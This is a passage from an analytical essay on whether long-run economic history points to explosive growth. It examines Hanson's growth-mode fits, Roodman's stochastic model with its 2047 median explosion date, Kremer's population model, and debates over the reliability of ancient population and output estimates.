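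Data since 2000 allow a test that Hanson could not have run. His preferred fit implies continuously compounded growth of about 5% a year in 2000, rising to 5.5% in 2020 and eventually to 11%. At those rates, output should have grown 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019. The sum of exponentials, with a 15-year doubling time, implies 2.4-fold growth. According to Roodman, world product doubled over that period.

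The direction of change is a bigger problem for the preferred fit than the size of the gap. In a later blog post, *How Much More Innovation Before Pause*, Hanson gives an average doubling time of 20 years since 1961 but 24 years since 1980. (Roodman's figure implies faster growth, probably because he values the output of poorer countries more highly.) Growth therefore slowed in decades when the fit required it to speed up. On the fitted curve, industry's weight takes nearly six centuries to go from 5% to 95%, so a few slow decades are weak evidence against the fit. But such a slow transition also means that the 6.3-year figure will stay untested for a long time.

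If the speed-up from farming to industry repeats, the next doubling time is D²/909, where D is industry's doubling time in years. Because D is squared, replacing the 6.3 years in the original fit with the measured 20 years lengthens the next doubling time from 2.3 weeks to a little over five months. If the larger speed-up from hunting to farming repeats instead, a D of 20 gives about a month. Either result would still mean growth far above Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. The change weakens the apparent regularity more than the conclusion, because the three speed-ups become about 150, 250 and 45, whereas the smallest in the original fit was 144.

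Hanson also compared the model with archaeological evidence in *Testing My Growth Model*. He argued that it rules out the separate revolution in human behaviour that many archaeologists had believed took place around 50,000 years ago. According to the model, growth should have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed 5,000 years ago. He cited finds consistent with this, including stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan full of artefacts typical of much later sites.

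These finds count against a sudden leap 50,000 years ago, but they are hard to reconcile with the May 2000 fit, in which the switch to farming is the sharp one. With a = 2.4, farming's weight goes from 5% to 95% in about 3,200 years, far less than 95,000. The blog post assumes instead that farming arrived about as smoothly as industry. Evidence for a very gradual start to farming therefore supports the general idea of modes but undermines the curve behind the published numbers.

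### Why there should be modes at all

Hanson's model has clear advantages over the population formula of 1960. Output stays finite at every date, and the switches fall at the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which historians had singled out long before anyone fitted these curves. The assumption about the next transition is also explicit, so a critic can accept the whole account of the past and still deny that AI, or anything else, will bring another transition that follows the same pattern.

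Hanson's models fit the data far better than the best hyperbola, which had an average error of 10% and became infinite in 2004. But this fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because each of his models has eight adjustable constants and a hyperbola has three. A commenter in the online discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a review by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, explains that each added constant is another source of uncertainty, so any particular set of three exponentials starts out less probable than a particular version of a simpler curve.

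In the same discussion, Roodman objects that Hanson never says how to measure the quality of a fit. Nearly any curve can "fit" if its author attributes the remaining gaps between curve and data to chance, so a proper test has to check that the gaps look random and don't run in the same direction for long stretches. Hanson's own description suggests that his fit would fail this test, because he attributes the main errors to fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, which means that neighbouring data points tend to fall on the same side of the curve.

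There is also no theory behind the sequence. Roodman points out that the model, taken literally, implies that every later mode was already growing among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, but was too small to notice. The farming economy of 2 million BCE would have been a fraction of one person's output, with about 650 zeros after the decimal point. Hanson suggests that a mode can't begin until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. This is plausible, and it explains why faster growth did not come earlier. It would also make the next transition predictable if anyone knew the threshold, but the fit gives no estimate of it.

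Farming is the easiest growth mode to explain. A commenter on Garfinkel's review suggests treating total food as the food people find plus the food they make. The food people find is limited, so the pattern of growth changes once they make more than they find. This is very nearly Hanson's sum of two terms. Industry is harder to explain. Garfinkel lists many ways in which industrial economies differ from farming ones, including fossil fuels, mass education, modern finance and organised research. The commenter replies that so many differences are a reason to expect gradual change, unless something made them all change together. Garfinkel regards Hanson's exponentials as the neatest alternative to a hyperbola, but thinks it even more likely that growth in each era was irregular and stayed below a rough upper limit.

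Hanson looked for the core of the industrial mode in science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took around a century to double. If a new mode always starts as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy, people could look for the next one now. Hanson thought it suggestive that computer hardware had been doubling every one to two years for decades. But he acknowledges that fast-growing sectors are common and that almost all of them slow down when the size of the surrounding economy limits them. His model provides no way to identify the exception in advance.

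### A cascade of modes

Hanson's curve stays finite if the number of modes is finite, but Roodman noticed that the forecasting rule implies further modes after the next one. If each new mode is over a hundred times faster than the last and lasts for a similar number of doublings, it also lasts less than a hundredth as long. With Hanson's figures, the next mode would last 7.6 doublings of 2.3 weeks each, or about 17 weeks. The one after it would last less than a day, and the one after that about eight minutes. These durations add up to a finite total, so infinitely many modes would fit into about four months after the next transition. A series of exponential modes that follows this rule therefore reaches a singularity in finite time, as hyperbolic growth does.

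Hanson accepts that we can't reasonably expect an infinite series of modes, and thinks growth would reach physical limits within a few decades at most. He is surely right. But a forecaster who expects physical limits to break the pattern after the next mode has to explain, on grounds other than past growth rates, why the pattern should hold until then. The argument lacks an account of how an economy could double in weeks.

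Hanson's candidate is the brain emulation, or "em", a computer copy of a particular human brain. On the Jim Rutt Show podcast, he argued that slow human population growth greatly limits economic growth, and that factories could make ems as fast as they could build the hardware. He estimated that an economy of ems might double roughly every month. This is an inside-view argument, and it offers a reason to expect a jump, which the 54 data points do not. Hanson also drew on the record of growth modes in his debate with Yudkowsky over how suddenly advanced AI would arrive.

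In later writing, Hanson is less confident that the next mode will come on schedule. *How Much More Innovation Before Pause* argues that innovation depends on the size of the economy and will stop, perhaps for centuries, as falling birth rates shrink the population. Hanson estimates that the world has about 60 to 90 more years' worth of innovation at the present pace before the pause. Cheap human-level AI would prevent the pause by replacing the missing people, but he thought it would be "quite a challenge" to build it in time. His doubt about AI predates the systems of 2026 and deserves less weight now than the demographic part of the argument.

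In September and October 2026, Hanson wrote mostly about culture and morality on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, and none of his posts from those months was about growth modes. In one post he warns that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless people find better ways to make cultures adapt. His model from 2000 does not include such a cycle, because each mode lasts until a faster one takes over.

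## Roodman's model of world output since 10,000 BCE

Roodman's own model of world output includes an explicit rule for how chance works, which he found missing from Hanson's, so it gives probabilities as well as a curve. When he fitted it to estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047. Roodman doesn't expect output to become infinite then or at any other time. He asks what we can still learn from a model that fits the data well but makes an impossible forecast.

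The paper dates from June 2020, but Roodman posted it to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, which can make the forecast look newer than it is.

### Growth, decay and chance

The model starts from the rule behind the 1960 population formula and adds two terms. In simplified form:

growth rate = s·Y^B + δ + random shock

Y is gross world product in billions of 1990 dollars. The first term makes the growth rate rise with output. With Roodman's estimates, s = 0.000147 and B = 0.55, this term is about 0.02% a year in 10,000 BCE, when Y was 1.6, and about 7% a year in 2019, when Y was 73,640. This rate doubles each time output grows by a factor of 3.5.

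The second term, δ, is a constant rate of loss that accounts for tools wearing out, people dying and societies forgetting skills. Its estimated value is about 0.003% a year, far too low for buildings or workers. Roodman suggests this rate could make sense if ideas are the stock that matters over millennia.

The third term stands for plagues, wars, inventions and everything else the model leaves out. Because growth depends on the level of output, a plague that halves output also lowers the growth rate from then on, and a lucky invention raises it. Roodman ran twenty simulated histories from the same starting point in 10,000 BCE. In one, which he imagines as a history where somebody invented the wheel a thousand years sooner, output reached infinity by 3000 BCE. In others, it had not done so by 5000 CE.

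Roodman then chose the constants by maximum likelihood, which selects the constants that make the whole observed series most probable. Given a set of constants and the observed value at one date, the model produces a range of probable values for the next date.

This requires a formula for the odds, and Roodman gave the shocks a mathematical form that has one. Economists use a closely related form to model interest rates. The drawback is that the shocks have to grow with output in a fixed way. At 2019's output, the fitted constants imply that a typical shock adds or removes about ten percentage points of growth in a single year, which is much more than world growth actually varies.

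### Why the errors matter when two curves look right

Earlier researchers mostly fitted a smooth curve to the data and measured how far each point lay from it. This treats the gaps as independent. But if world output was above the curve in 1900, it was probably still above it in 1913, so the second gap adds little new evidence. Counting both in full makes the curve look more certain than it is.

Large errors can also be hard to see on a graph. Roodman plots output against the number of years left before 2047, with both on logarithmic scales, and the points fall close to a straight line. On those axes, the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from the line. Several decades of slow growth in the twentieth century are barely visible too, although they matter a great deal for forecasting the twenty-first.

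Michael Kremer's 1993 study of population had already predicted each observation from the one before, but it added a single random error to each interval and did not model how shocks within the interval would compound. Roodman compared the two methods by simulating histories in which the true B was 0.552 and using each method to estimate it. Kremer's method gave estimates with a standard deviation of 0.136 that were slightly too high on average, while Roodman's gave estimates with a standard deviation of 0.05 and almost no bias. Roodman's method was bound to do well because the simulated histories followed his model, but the test does show how much the choice of method can affect precision.

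The paper also tests the model against steady exponential growth, which it decisively rejects. This is an easy test to pass, since hardly anyone believes that the economy has grown at one constant rate for 12,000 years. A harder test would compare the model with acceleration that stopped in the twentieth century, or with Hanson's sequence of growth modes, but the paper makes neither comparison.

### The forecast and its variants

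In Roodman's preferred fit, B is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, and the median explosion date is 2047 with a standard error of eight years. Starting from 2019's output, the model gives a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output never becomes infinite. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make the explosion possible rather than almost certain, but it made almost no difference. The smooth curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037, nearly seven times the output of 2019.

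That tiny probability assumes that the equation and the fitted constants are both correct. It accounts for random variation, but not for the possibility that growth follows a different rule, which is how the 1960 forecast failed.

Roodman reran the model on other data:

| Data | Scale effect B | Median explosion date | Standard error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output from 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 |
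| The same, with annual figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 14 |
| Output from 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 |
| The same, with annual figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 9 |
| Preferred data, with early output lowered | 0.49 | 2050 | not given |
| Preferred data, with early output raised | 0.62 | 2043 | not given |
| Population from 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.56 | 2175 | 48 |

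Roodman tested how much errors in the ancient figures affect the projected date of the singularity. He divided output in 10,000 BCE by 2.7, reduced later figures by progressively less, and left today's almost unchanged. He then raised the figures by the same factors instead. The projected date moved by just three or four years. However, the test only covers errors that all run in the same direction.

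The choice between annual and ten-yearly figures after 1950 matters far more, because it moves the date by 26 years. The model allows for the spacing of the data, so in principle the choice should make little difference. But economies tend to fall below trend in a recession and then recover, and the model doesn't include this recovery. Roodman thinks the annual figures therefore bias B downwards. He only "mildly" prefers the version that gives 2047.

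The population date is the latest because the data include the fall in birth rates, which pushes the projected explosion about 150 years past the date von Foerster and his colleagues gave. Roodman also tried output per person, for the world and for France, which he used to represent the richest economies. These fits give 2028 and 2065, but they describe the past badly. In both, the typical path simulated from 10,000 BCE explodes before 6600 BCE.

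### Where the model misses

If the model is right, the actual values should be equally likely to fall at any percentile of its predictions, with no pattern from one date to the next. The fits with annual data fail both parts of this test. The preferred fit passes the first part, though perhaps only because 35 observations are too few to expose a problem. It fails the second because its misses come in long runs.

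The first run covers the industrial revolution. Using only data up to 1700, Roodman simulated the years to 1820 and found that actual output that year was higher than in 95% of the simulations. He repeated this for later dates, each time adding the data up to the previous one. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the data by then included the earlier acceleration. Growth in the nineteenth century seems to have broken with the past, as historians have long said.

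The second run goes the other way. In the preferred fit, each value from 1960 onwards falls lower in its predicted range than the last. Roodman's constants and data series show why:

| Decade | Growth rate implied at the start of the decade | Measured growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 1960s | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1970s | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980s | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 1990s | 4.1% | 3.1% |
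| 2000s | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

The growth rate implied by the curve rises steadily because output does. Measured growth was more than twice the implied rate in the 1950s and 1960s, fell below it in the 1980s, and was little more than half of it by the 2010s. The curve passes close to today's level of output partly because the fast and slow decades offset each other. But the forecast depends on the growth rate, which the curve badly overestimates for the most recent years.

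The predicted explosion date has moved later as a result. With data ending in 2000, the median date was 2031, 31 years away. Adding data through 2019 moved the median to 2047, 28 years away, so the predicted explosion came only three years closer over 19 years. When Roodman used De Long's estimates of past output, also ending in 2000, the median was 2022, which has already passed.

Growth since 2019 has also been slower than the fitted equation implies, which is more than 7% a year at any level of output above 2019's. The International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) puts world growth at 3.3% in 2024. Xinhua's *IMF lowers global growth forecast for 2026 to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports an estimate of 3.4% for 2025, and the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) projects 3.0% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027.

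World output rose by less than 22% between 2019 and 2025, because the pandemic recession kept average growth below 3.4% a year. The model's median for that period, calculated from the published constants, is a rise of about 54%. But the model's shocks are so large that roughly one simulated path in five falls below 22%, so six slow years can't refute the model by themselves. They count against it mainly because they follow four decades in which growth was also too low for the model.

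A rough correction is to keep B at 0.55 and restart the curve from the 2025 growth rate of 3.4%. Output then reaches infinity in about 54 years (1 divided by 0.55 × 0.034), around 2080. This isn't a better forecast, since it assumes that acceleration is about to resume after half a century without any. But it delays the explosion by more than thirty years, because current growth is slower than the model predicts.

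### Has growth already peaked?

Magnus Vinding, in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (2021), takes these misses as a sign that the model does not describe the world's current path. Roodman's percentiles are nearly all high from 1600 to 1970 and all low from 1980 to 2019, and they tend to fall over time.

In a separate essay on the future of growth, Vinding argues that the fastest growth in history may already be behind us. He measures time in doublings of the economy instead of years. World output has doubled three times since 1965, when it was growing at around 6% a year, and it now grows at around 3%. Earlier in history, he says, growth was always faster after three doublings, apart from rare fluctuations. The result is the same over the four doublings since 1955.

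In Roodman's model, growth depends on the size of the economy and not on the date, so doublings of output are the right unit for testing it. Three doublings should have multiplied the growth rate by about 3.2. Measuring the slowdown in years makes it look like a brief pause at the end of a 12,000-year record, which understates the model's failure.

Roodman replies, in effect, that history contains other slowdowns, and that each ended in a burst of innovation. In his data, for example, world output doubled between 1000 and 500 BCE, then took about 1,100 years to double again. Someone in 600 CE could have wrongly concluded that growth had peaked a thousand years earlier. But that slowdown lasted only about one doubling, so the present one is still the longest on Vinding's measure.

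The slowdown is also less steady than "peak growth" suggests. In Roodman's series, nearly all of the fall in growth came between the 1960s and the 1980s, and growth was somewhat faster after 2000 than in the two decades before. Slower population growth accounts for a little more than half of the drop from 5.0% in the 1960s to 3.6% in the 2010s, and slower growth in output per person accounts for the rest. The growth figures alone can't show whether either slowdown is permanent.

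Another of Vinding's reasons to expect a peak at some point is that physics rules out growth at present rates for very long. He cites a calculation by Hanson which implies that, after about 3,000 more years of such growth, every atom in the galaxy would have to support an economy as large as one person's at today's living standards. Growth must therefore eventually slow to almost nothing, so there must be some period when it was fastest. This does not show whether the peak was in the 1960s or is still to come. Vinding claims only that a past peak has a "non-trivial" probability, and he allows that a new growth mode of Hanson's kind could still arrive.

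### Starting a million years ago

When Roodman starts the model in 1 million BCE, using annual data after 1950, it gives a 97.8% chance that growth never takes off. In one of the 99 histories he simulated from that date, the economy took off within 250,000 years, and in the other 98 it never escaped decline.

The cause is the loss term, δ. In a very small economy, losses outweigh the slow growth, and output tends to shrink towards nothing. With the fitted constants, the break-even point is about $77 million a year, enough to support some 190,000 people at subsistence. Roodman's series starts below that, with 125,000 people and $50 million. Early humans would have needed a run of good luck to pass the break-even point, after which growth would have tended to sustain itself.

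Roodman offers two explanations for why humans got past it anyway. The first is observer selection, which the physicist Brandon Carter discussed in 1974 as the anthropic principle. Nobody could study economic history in a world where humanity died out early. If there were many histories and only one in fifty led to a modern economy, every economist would still live in one of those few. So takeoff could have been improbable, as the model implies, and the fact that it happened would not count against the model.

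The second explanation is that the model is wrong, or at least badly incomplete. For most of history, living standards stayed roughly stable because a rise in output per person led to population growth, which brought income back down to subsistence. A model with only one variable can't reproduce this pattern. The model also applies the same constants before and after the evolution of language, which changed how fast ideas could spread. Roodman thinks the model is "surely" incomplete in this way, though he doesn't rule out the first explanation.

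The evidence favours the second explanation. Observer selection can explain why we see a takeoff, but not why the real path looks so unlike the simulated ones. The actual economy stayed tiny for hundreds of thousands of years without collapsing, and none of the 99 simulated histories did the same. The estimated 97.8% chance of no takeoff is also sensitive to the choice of data. It falls to 61% when the model is fitted to one figure per decade after 1950, with a standard error of 51 percentage points, so the data barely constrain it. In the preferred fit, which starts in 10,000 BCE with four million people, the chance is less than one in a billion.

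Selection has little effect on the forecast from 2019. Today's economy is about a million times larger than the break-even point, so under the model it has almost no chance of falling below that point.

### What the infinity might mean

Roodman traces the infinity to a feature of ordinary growth theory. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. With four times as much to reinvest, the next generation adds four units to each input instead of one, taking each from 2 to 6. Each input has tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36, compared with a fourfold rise in the first generation.

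Economists usually avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the economy does. Once Roodman let output affect every input, the simulated economy almost never settled into steady growth, but either exploded or decayed. In one pair of simulations, the starting levels of technology, capital and skills differed by only 0.3%, yet one economy exploded and the other withered away.

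This instability can persist even if research keeps getting harder. An exponent in the model sets how existing technology affects the return on research spending. At zero, existing technology has no effect, and at −3, each doubling of technology cuts the advance from a given amount of spending to an eighth. Roodman estimates the exponent at about −3, using American data that the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues collected. With his illustrative constants, the economy stays explosive unless the exponent is below −9.

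That margin depends heavily on the assumption that richer societies have more people. If population is held constant and Roodman's other constants are unchanged, his stability condition puts the limit at about −1.6, so an exponent of −3 no longer produces an explosion. This fits Davidson's explanation that growth stopped accelerating because rising incomes no longer led to larger families.

Like Johansen and Sornette, Roodman thinks an infinity marks the limit of a model, and he looks for what his own leaves out. In his equations, every discovery spreads around the world instantly and people reinvest the proceeds at once. Real inventions take time to spread, and any delay keeps output finite. But output could still become enormous, and Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause. He adds that if AI systems are doing the accounting a century from now, they may count the welfare of artificial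 minds as part of world product.

The model also leaves out the natural resources that production uses up. Roodman added a stock of resources that economic activity depletes and that renews itself by only 0.1% a year. This speeds up growth at first, and the explosion begins about a thousand years earlier than in the same simulation with fixed resources. Then the economy exhausts the stock, and output falls almost to zero.

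One reader who replied to the Open Philanthropy post was dismayed that this collapse had received almost no discussion, given how many people in that community worry about catastrophe. The simulation answers a common objection to accelerating-growth models by showing that such a model can match a long acceleration without predicting infinite output. It is not a forecast of collapse, because Roodman chose the depletion rate for illustration and the simulated people keep using up resources at the same rate while their economy fails.

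Roodman concludes from both outcomes that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth make it look, and that either a boom or a collapse is more likely than recent data alone would suggest. Another reader of the post considered the handling of randomness a useful technical improvement but said it brought no new insight into whether an explosion is coming. That seems right as far as the date is concerned. Kremer and others had already shown that a simple accelerating curve fits most of the past, and Roodman's more careful statistics mainly make it possible to see where the curve stops fitting.

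## Can premodern growth be measured well enough to extrapolate?

Roodman's curve stops fitting in recent decades, where the data are best. The early figures in his series are estimates that may be badly wrong, since nobody counted people or output in 5000 BCE, so a curve that fits them may not match actual growth. Both Roodman's accelerating curve and Hanson's growth modes depend on such estimates, many of which reached growth economics through a single paper.

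### Kremer's model of people and ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied an economic theory for the 1960 population formula. Output depends on technology A, population p and a fixed amount of land:

output = A·p^α

The exponent α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less output than the one before. Income per person therefore falls as population rises. Like Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that changes in population always bring income per person back to the same level, so better technology eventually increases the population but not income per person. If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises the population by about 3%.

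The model then connects people to technology. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, and Kremer assumes that each person is equally likely to invent something whatever the size of the population. If g is each person's contribution, technology grows at the rate g·p. Putting the two halves together gives

population growth rate = g·p/(1 − α)

This is the 1960 rule with a scale effect B of 1.

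Kremer tested the prediction on 37 intervals between one million BCE and 1990, by regressing the growth rate in each interval on the population at its start:

growth rate (% a year) = 0.52 × population (billions) − 0.002

The constant is close to zero, as the model requires, and the line accounts for 92% of the variation. When Kremer estimated the exponent from the data instead of fixing it, he got values from 0.9 to 1.4.

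The good fit comes mostly from recent centuries. In the 21 intervals that begin before 1500, the population never exceeds 360 million, so more than half of the observations lie in the lowest 8% of its range. A line fitted to the modern points will pass close to all the early ones, whether or not growth was accelerating before 1500.

A second test avoids this problem. Around 10,000 BCE, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. By 1500, the regions' order by technology matched their order by land area. The Old World led, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania, whose people lacked even bone tools. The inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the odds of this order arising by chance at 1 in 120.

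This is probably his best evidence, because it needs a ranking rather than accurate head counts. But five regions are a small sample, and a larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could have produced the same order.

Kremer did not forecast a singularity. In the fuller version of his model, rising incomes eventually bring on the demographic transition.

### Where the ancient numbers come from

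Kremer took his figures for 10,000 BCE to 1900 from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. Ben Garfinkel tried to trace the oldest figures to their source in *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (September 2020). As far as he could tell, all the figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades before Kremer's paper. Seven of Kremer's 37 observations fall in that period. For still earlier times, McEvedy and Jones relied partly on how densely gorillas live today, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* (Newberry 2023).

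The figures for later centuries are also weak. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021, later published in the *Journal of Economic History*) examined how McEvedy and Jones arrived at their numbers. Where they had no evidence, they often copied the growth of a country they thought similar. They give Afghanistan exactly half of Iran's population at every date before 1900, and they give Kenya and Uganda identical populations until 1800. For Burma, their estimates go back to 400 BCE, but the earliest record they cite is a count of houses in 1783. They acknowledged that they occasionally guessed.

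McEvedy and Jones sometimes chose a number because it suited their idea of how population grows. They defended their low total for 1 CE by saying that it fitted better on an exponentially rising curve. Kremer considered this kind of bias and argued that it would work against him, since smoothing the data towards steady growth should hide any acceleration. Random errors should hide it too, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too fast, while the model predicts slow growth from a low population. Both points are right in general, but the low figure for 1 CE had the opposite effect, because it makes growth look slower before that date and faster after it.

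Agreement between sources is weak evidence that they are accurate, because later compilers reused the atlas. Newberry finds that the widely used HYDE database is essentially the same series with better modern figures, and that the economic historian Angus Maddison drew heavily on the atlas for the years before 1500. Scholars who have worked independently disagree much more. Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015) reports that serious estimates of the Roman Empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three, even though some Roman census totals survive. Estimates for the Americas in 1492 differ by a factor of twenty. HYDE's compilers put the margin of error in their figures at 10% for 1800, 25% for 1700, 75% for 1 CE and 95% for 10,000 BCE, and those margins are partly a matter of judgement.

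Estimates of ancient output depend on the same population figures. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (De Long 1998), the source of the series Hanson used, starts from Kremer's populations. Between 1820 and the Second World War, world income per person was about $1,165 higher for each extra percentage point of population growth. De Long assumed that this relationship also held before 1820 and used it to estimate earlier incomes from population growth. An error in the population of 1 CE therefore enters his output series twice, through the number of people and through their estimated income. Roodman's output estimate for 10,000 BCE is simpler, at $1.6 billion for four million people, or $400 each.

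Even with perfect records, economists would still have to decide what counts as growth. De Long estimated that three-quarters of today's spending goes on goods that did not exist in 1800, and he multiplied modern income by four to allow for this, a step he called somewhat arbitrary. World output rose 234-fold between 1800 and 2000 with this adjustment and 59-fold without it. Anton Howes, an economic historian who joined the discussion of Garfinkel's review, described a similar problem with English wages. They did not pass their medieval level until the nineteenth century if valued by what a farm labourer of the time bought, but rose steadily from about 1500 if valued by what a middle-class American buys today.

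### How much depends on the population of 1 CE

Kremer argued that population growth accelerated even before the industrial revolution, from 0.037% a year between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE to 0.073% a year between 1 CE and 1600. The comparison depends on his estimate of 170 million people in 1 CE. The table changes that estimate but keeps his populations for 10,000 BCE (4 million) and 1500 (425 million).

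| Population in 1 CE | Growth a year, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Growth a year, 1 CE to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million (Kremer's figure divided by 1.5) | 0.033% | 0.088% |
| 170 million (Kremer's figure) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 255 million (Kremer's figure multiplied by 1.5) | 0.042% | 0.034% |
| 300 million (the demographer John Durand's estimate) | 0.043% | 0.023% |

If the true population in 1 CE was 1.5 times Kremer's figure, the growth rate fell after that date instead of rising. If the population was lower by the same factor, the growth rate nearly tripled. The acceleration disappears at a population of about 230 million, or about 280 million if the second period runs to 1600, as Kremer's did. Durand's estimate is higher than both, and an error of a factor of 1.5 is well within HYDE's margin.

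The figure for 5000 BCE matters just as much. In Kremer's series, population grew by 0.004% a year from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, then by 0.071% a year until 1 CE, which is faster than it grew over the next 1,500 years. Growth therefore seems to accelerate after 1 CE only because the slow first 5,000 years lower the earlier average. Scholars disagree most about this part of the record. Kremer puts the population in 4000 BCE at 7 million, while the ecologist Edward Deevey, whose figures Kremer used for the Stone Age, put it at 86.5 million.

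### Garfinkel's test of steady acceleration

Garfinkel set out to test what he called the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, which holds that the growth rate of the world economy tended to rise in proportion to the economy's size from the start of farming until the twentieth century. The alternative he had in mind was that growth went from slow to fast just once, over the few centuries around the industrial revolution, with no long trend leading up to the change.

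Garfinkel first fitted the equation with B to the historical estimates of world population from 10,000 BCE, adding later observations one at a time. B was not significantly above zero until about 1750. For the data up to 1700, the plausible range was roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes steady exponential growth (B = 0) but excludes Kremer's B of 1. Giving longer intervals more weight made B significantly positive for most of the period, but that result depended on one interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BCE. When he removed it, he found no evidence of acceleration until roughly the industrial revolution.

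He also showed that a regression on the whole of history can't distinguish a sudden rise in growth from a gradual one. If there had been no growth before 1700 and a steady 2% a year afterwards, the same method would still give a B well above zero. A positive B shows only that growth rose at some point, which nobody disputes.

Radiocarbon dates provide evidence about population that does not rely on the atlas. More people leave behind more charcoal and bone, so archaeologists count the dated remains from each period in a region and correct for material that has since decayed. Most of the graphs that Garfinkel examined show a short, steep rise, which archaeologists often attribute to the start of intensive farming, and many then level off or decline. During the millennia that contain these rises, population grew about as fast as the standard estimates give for 1 to 1500 CE. If these figures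 are right, growth from 1 to 1500 CE was no faster than in some earlier millennia. Garfinkel relied on published graphs and did no statistical analysis of his own, and he gave a one-in-three chance that these data are useless for choosing between the two views.

He had also hoped to use genetic estimates of past population. A commenter pointed out that these measure "effective" population size, which can fall while the number of living people rises, for example when one tribe wipes out another and takes its land.

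China has unusually long census records, so its population series is the least speculative historical one. In the atlas figures that Kremer reprints, China had 63 million people in 200 CE, 50 million in 800, 115 million in 1200 and 81 million in 1400. The population grew by an average of 0.02% a year over those 1,200 years, but it swung so widely that almost any smooth curve misses most of the points. In Kremer's regression, the link between population and growth in China is significant only when the data extend to 1750.

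Garfinkel concluded that there is very little evidence for a long hyperbolic trend, and that a one-off change fits the data at least as well. He also stressed how little anyone knows about premodern growth, so his result doesn't show that growth was steady before 1700.

He prefers a one-off change mainly because of the historical evidence. He says most prominent economic historians favour it, and the industrial revolution happened in a particular place. China was similarly advanced and had about 30 times as many people as Britain, yet historians usually find negligible technical progress there in the same period. Kremer's model allows for a country that grows rich on ideas from elsewhere, but it doesn't explain why so many of the ideas came from such a small population.

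The economic historian Robert Allen offers one account of how the change could have begun. Expanding trade made English wages unusually high while coal was unusually cheap, so it paid to invent machines that saved labour. Garfinkel adds that farming economies got nearly all their energy from plants, as food, fodder or firewood, and that fossil fuels removed this limit.

A sharp rise in living standards does not by itself prove a one-off change. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) presents a growth model in which income per person barely moves for thousands of years, while technology and population keep rising, and then takes off. A graph of income from that model would appear to show a sudden break.

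### The replies from Christiano and Roodman

Christiano, who had helped shape Scott Alexander's argument about population and AI, accepted the criticism that the population figures for 1 to 1500 CE are probably too poor to use, and showed how much had depended on them. If population grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000, which is far too much, so growth must have sped up. If it only doubled between 1 CE and 1500, the same calculation gives a factor of about 100, which is much closer to what may have happened.

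But he did not think this should change many minds. People who discard bad data fall back on what they already found plausible, and Christiano found continuous acceleration more plausible because it needs fewer adjustable constants than Hanson's three exponentials. The idea of separate revolutions also comes largely from the kind of historical guesswork that Garfinkel distrusts in the population figures. And the three exponentials fit badly after 1500, when the data improve. In Kremer's series, population growth rose gradually rather than in a single jump, from 0.18% a year between 1500 and 1700 to 0.49% between 1700 and 1900 and 0.87% between 1900 and 1950.

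Christiano found the radiocarbon graphs no more convincing. The rise comes at a different date in each region, and a model of continuous acceleration with random fluctuations produces similar graphs. He thought only the Chinese series might count as evidence on its own, and he expected Roodman's model to fit it better than a series of exponentials would, once both allowed for noise.

Garfinkel answered that the rise after 1500 does not distinguish the two views, since a change that took several centuries would also look gradual. At the start of that period, potatoes and maize from the Americas raised populations in Europe and Asia, a lucky gain that was unlikely to be repeated. China's population doubled in the eighteenth century, and Christiano wondered whether this showed China accelerating towards its own industrial revolution. Garfinkel replied that new crops and wider markets explained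 most of the increase. By one estimate, China's income per person fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840, and its industrial sector shrank by half.

Christiano's appeal to simplicity is reasonable, but it supports the accelerating curve only where that curve fits the data. He acknowledged that the slow growth of recent decades is unlikely under continuous acceleration, while a one-off change followed by steady growth fits it better.

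Roodman mostly sided with Christiano, and added that Garfinkel had tested the wrong value of B. Kremer's version requires B to equal 1, but growth is hyperbolic for any B above zero, including Roodman's own 0.55. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above zero was the more important question, and that his document had mixed it up with whether B equals 1. His result for the years before 1700 is much weaker evidence against the broader claim, since most of its range, −0.2 to 0.5, is positive. The early data are therefore consistent with a B above zero but don't establish it.

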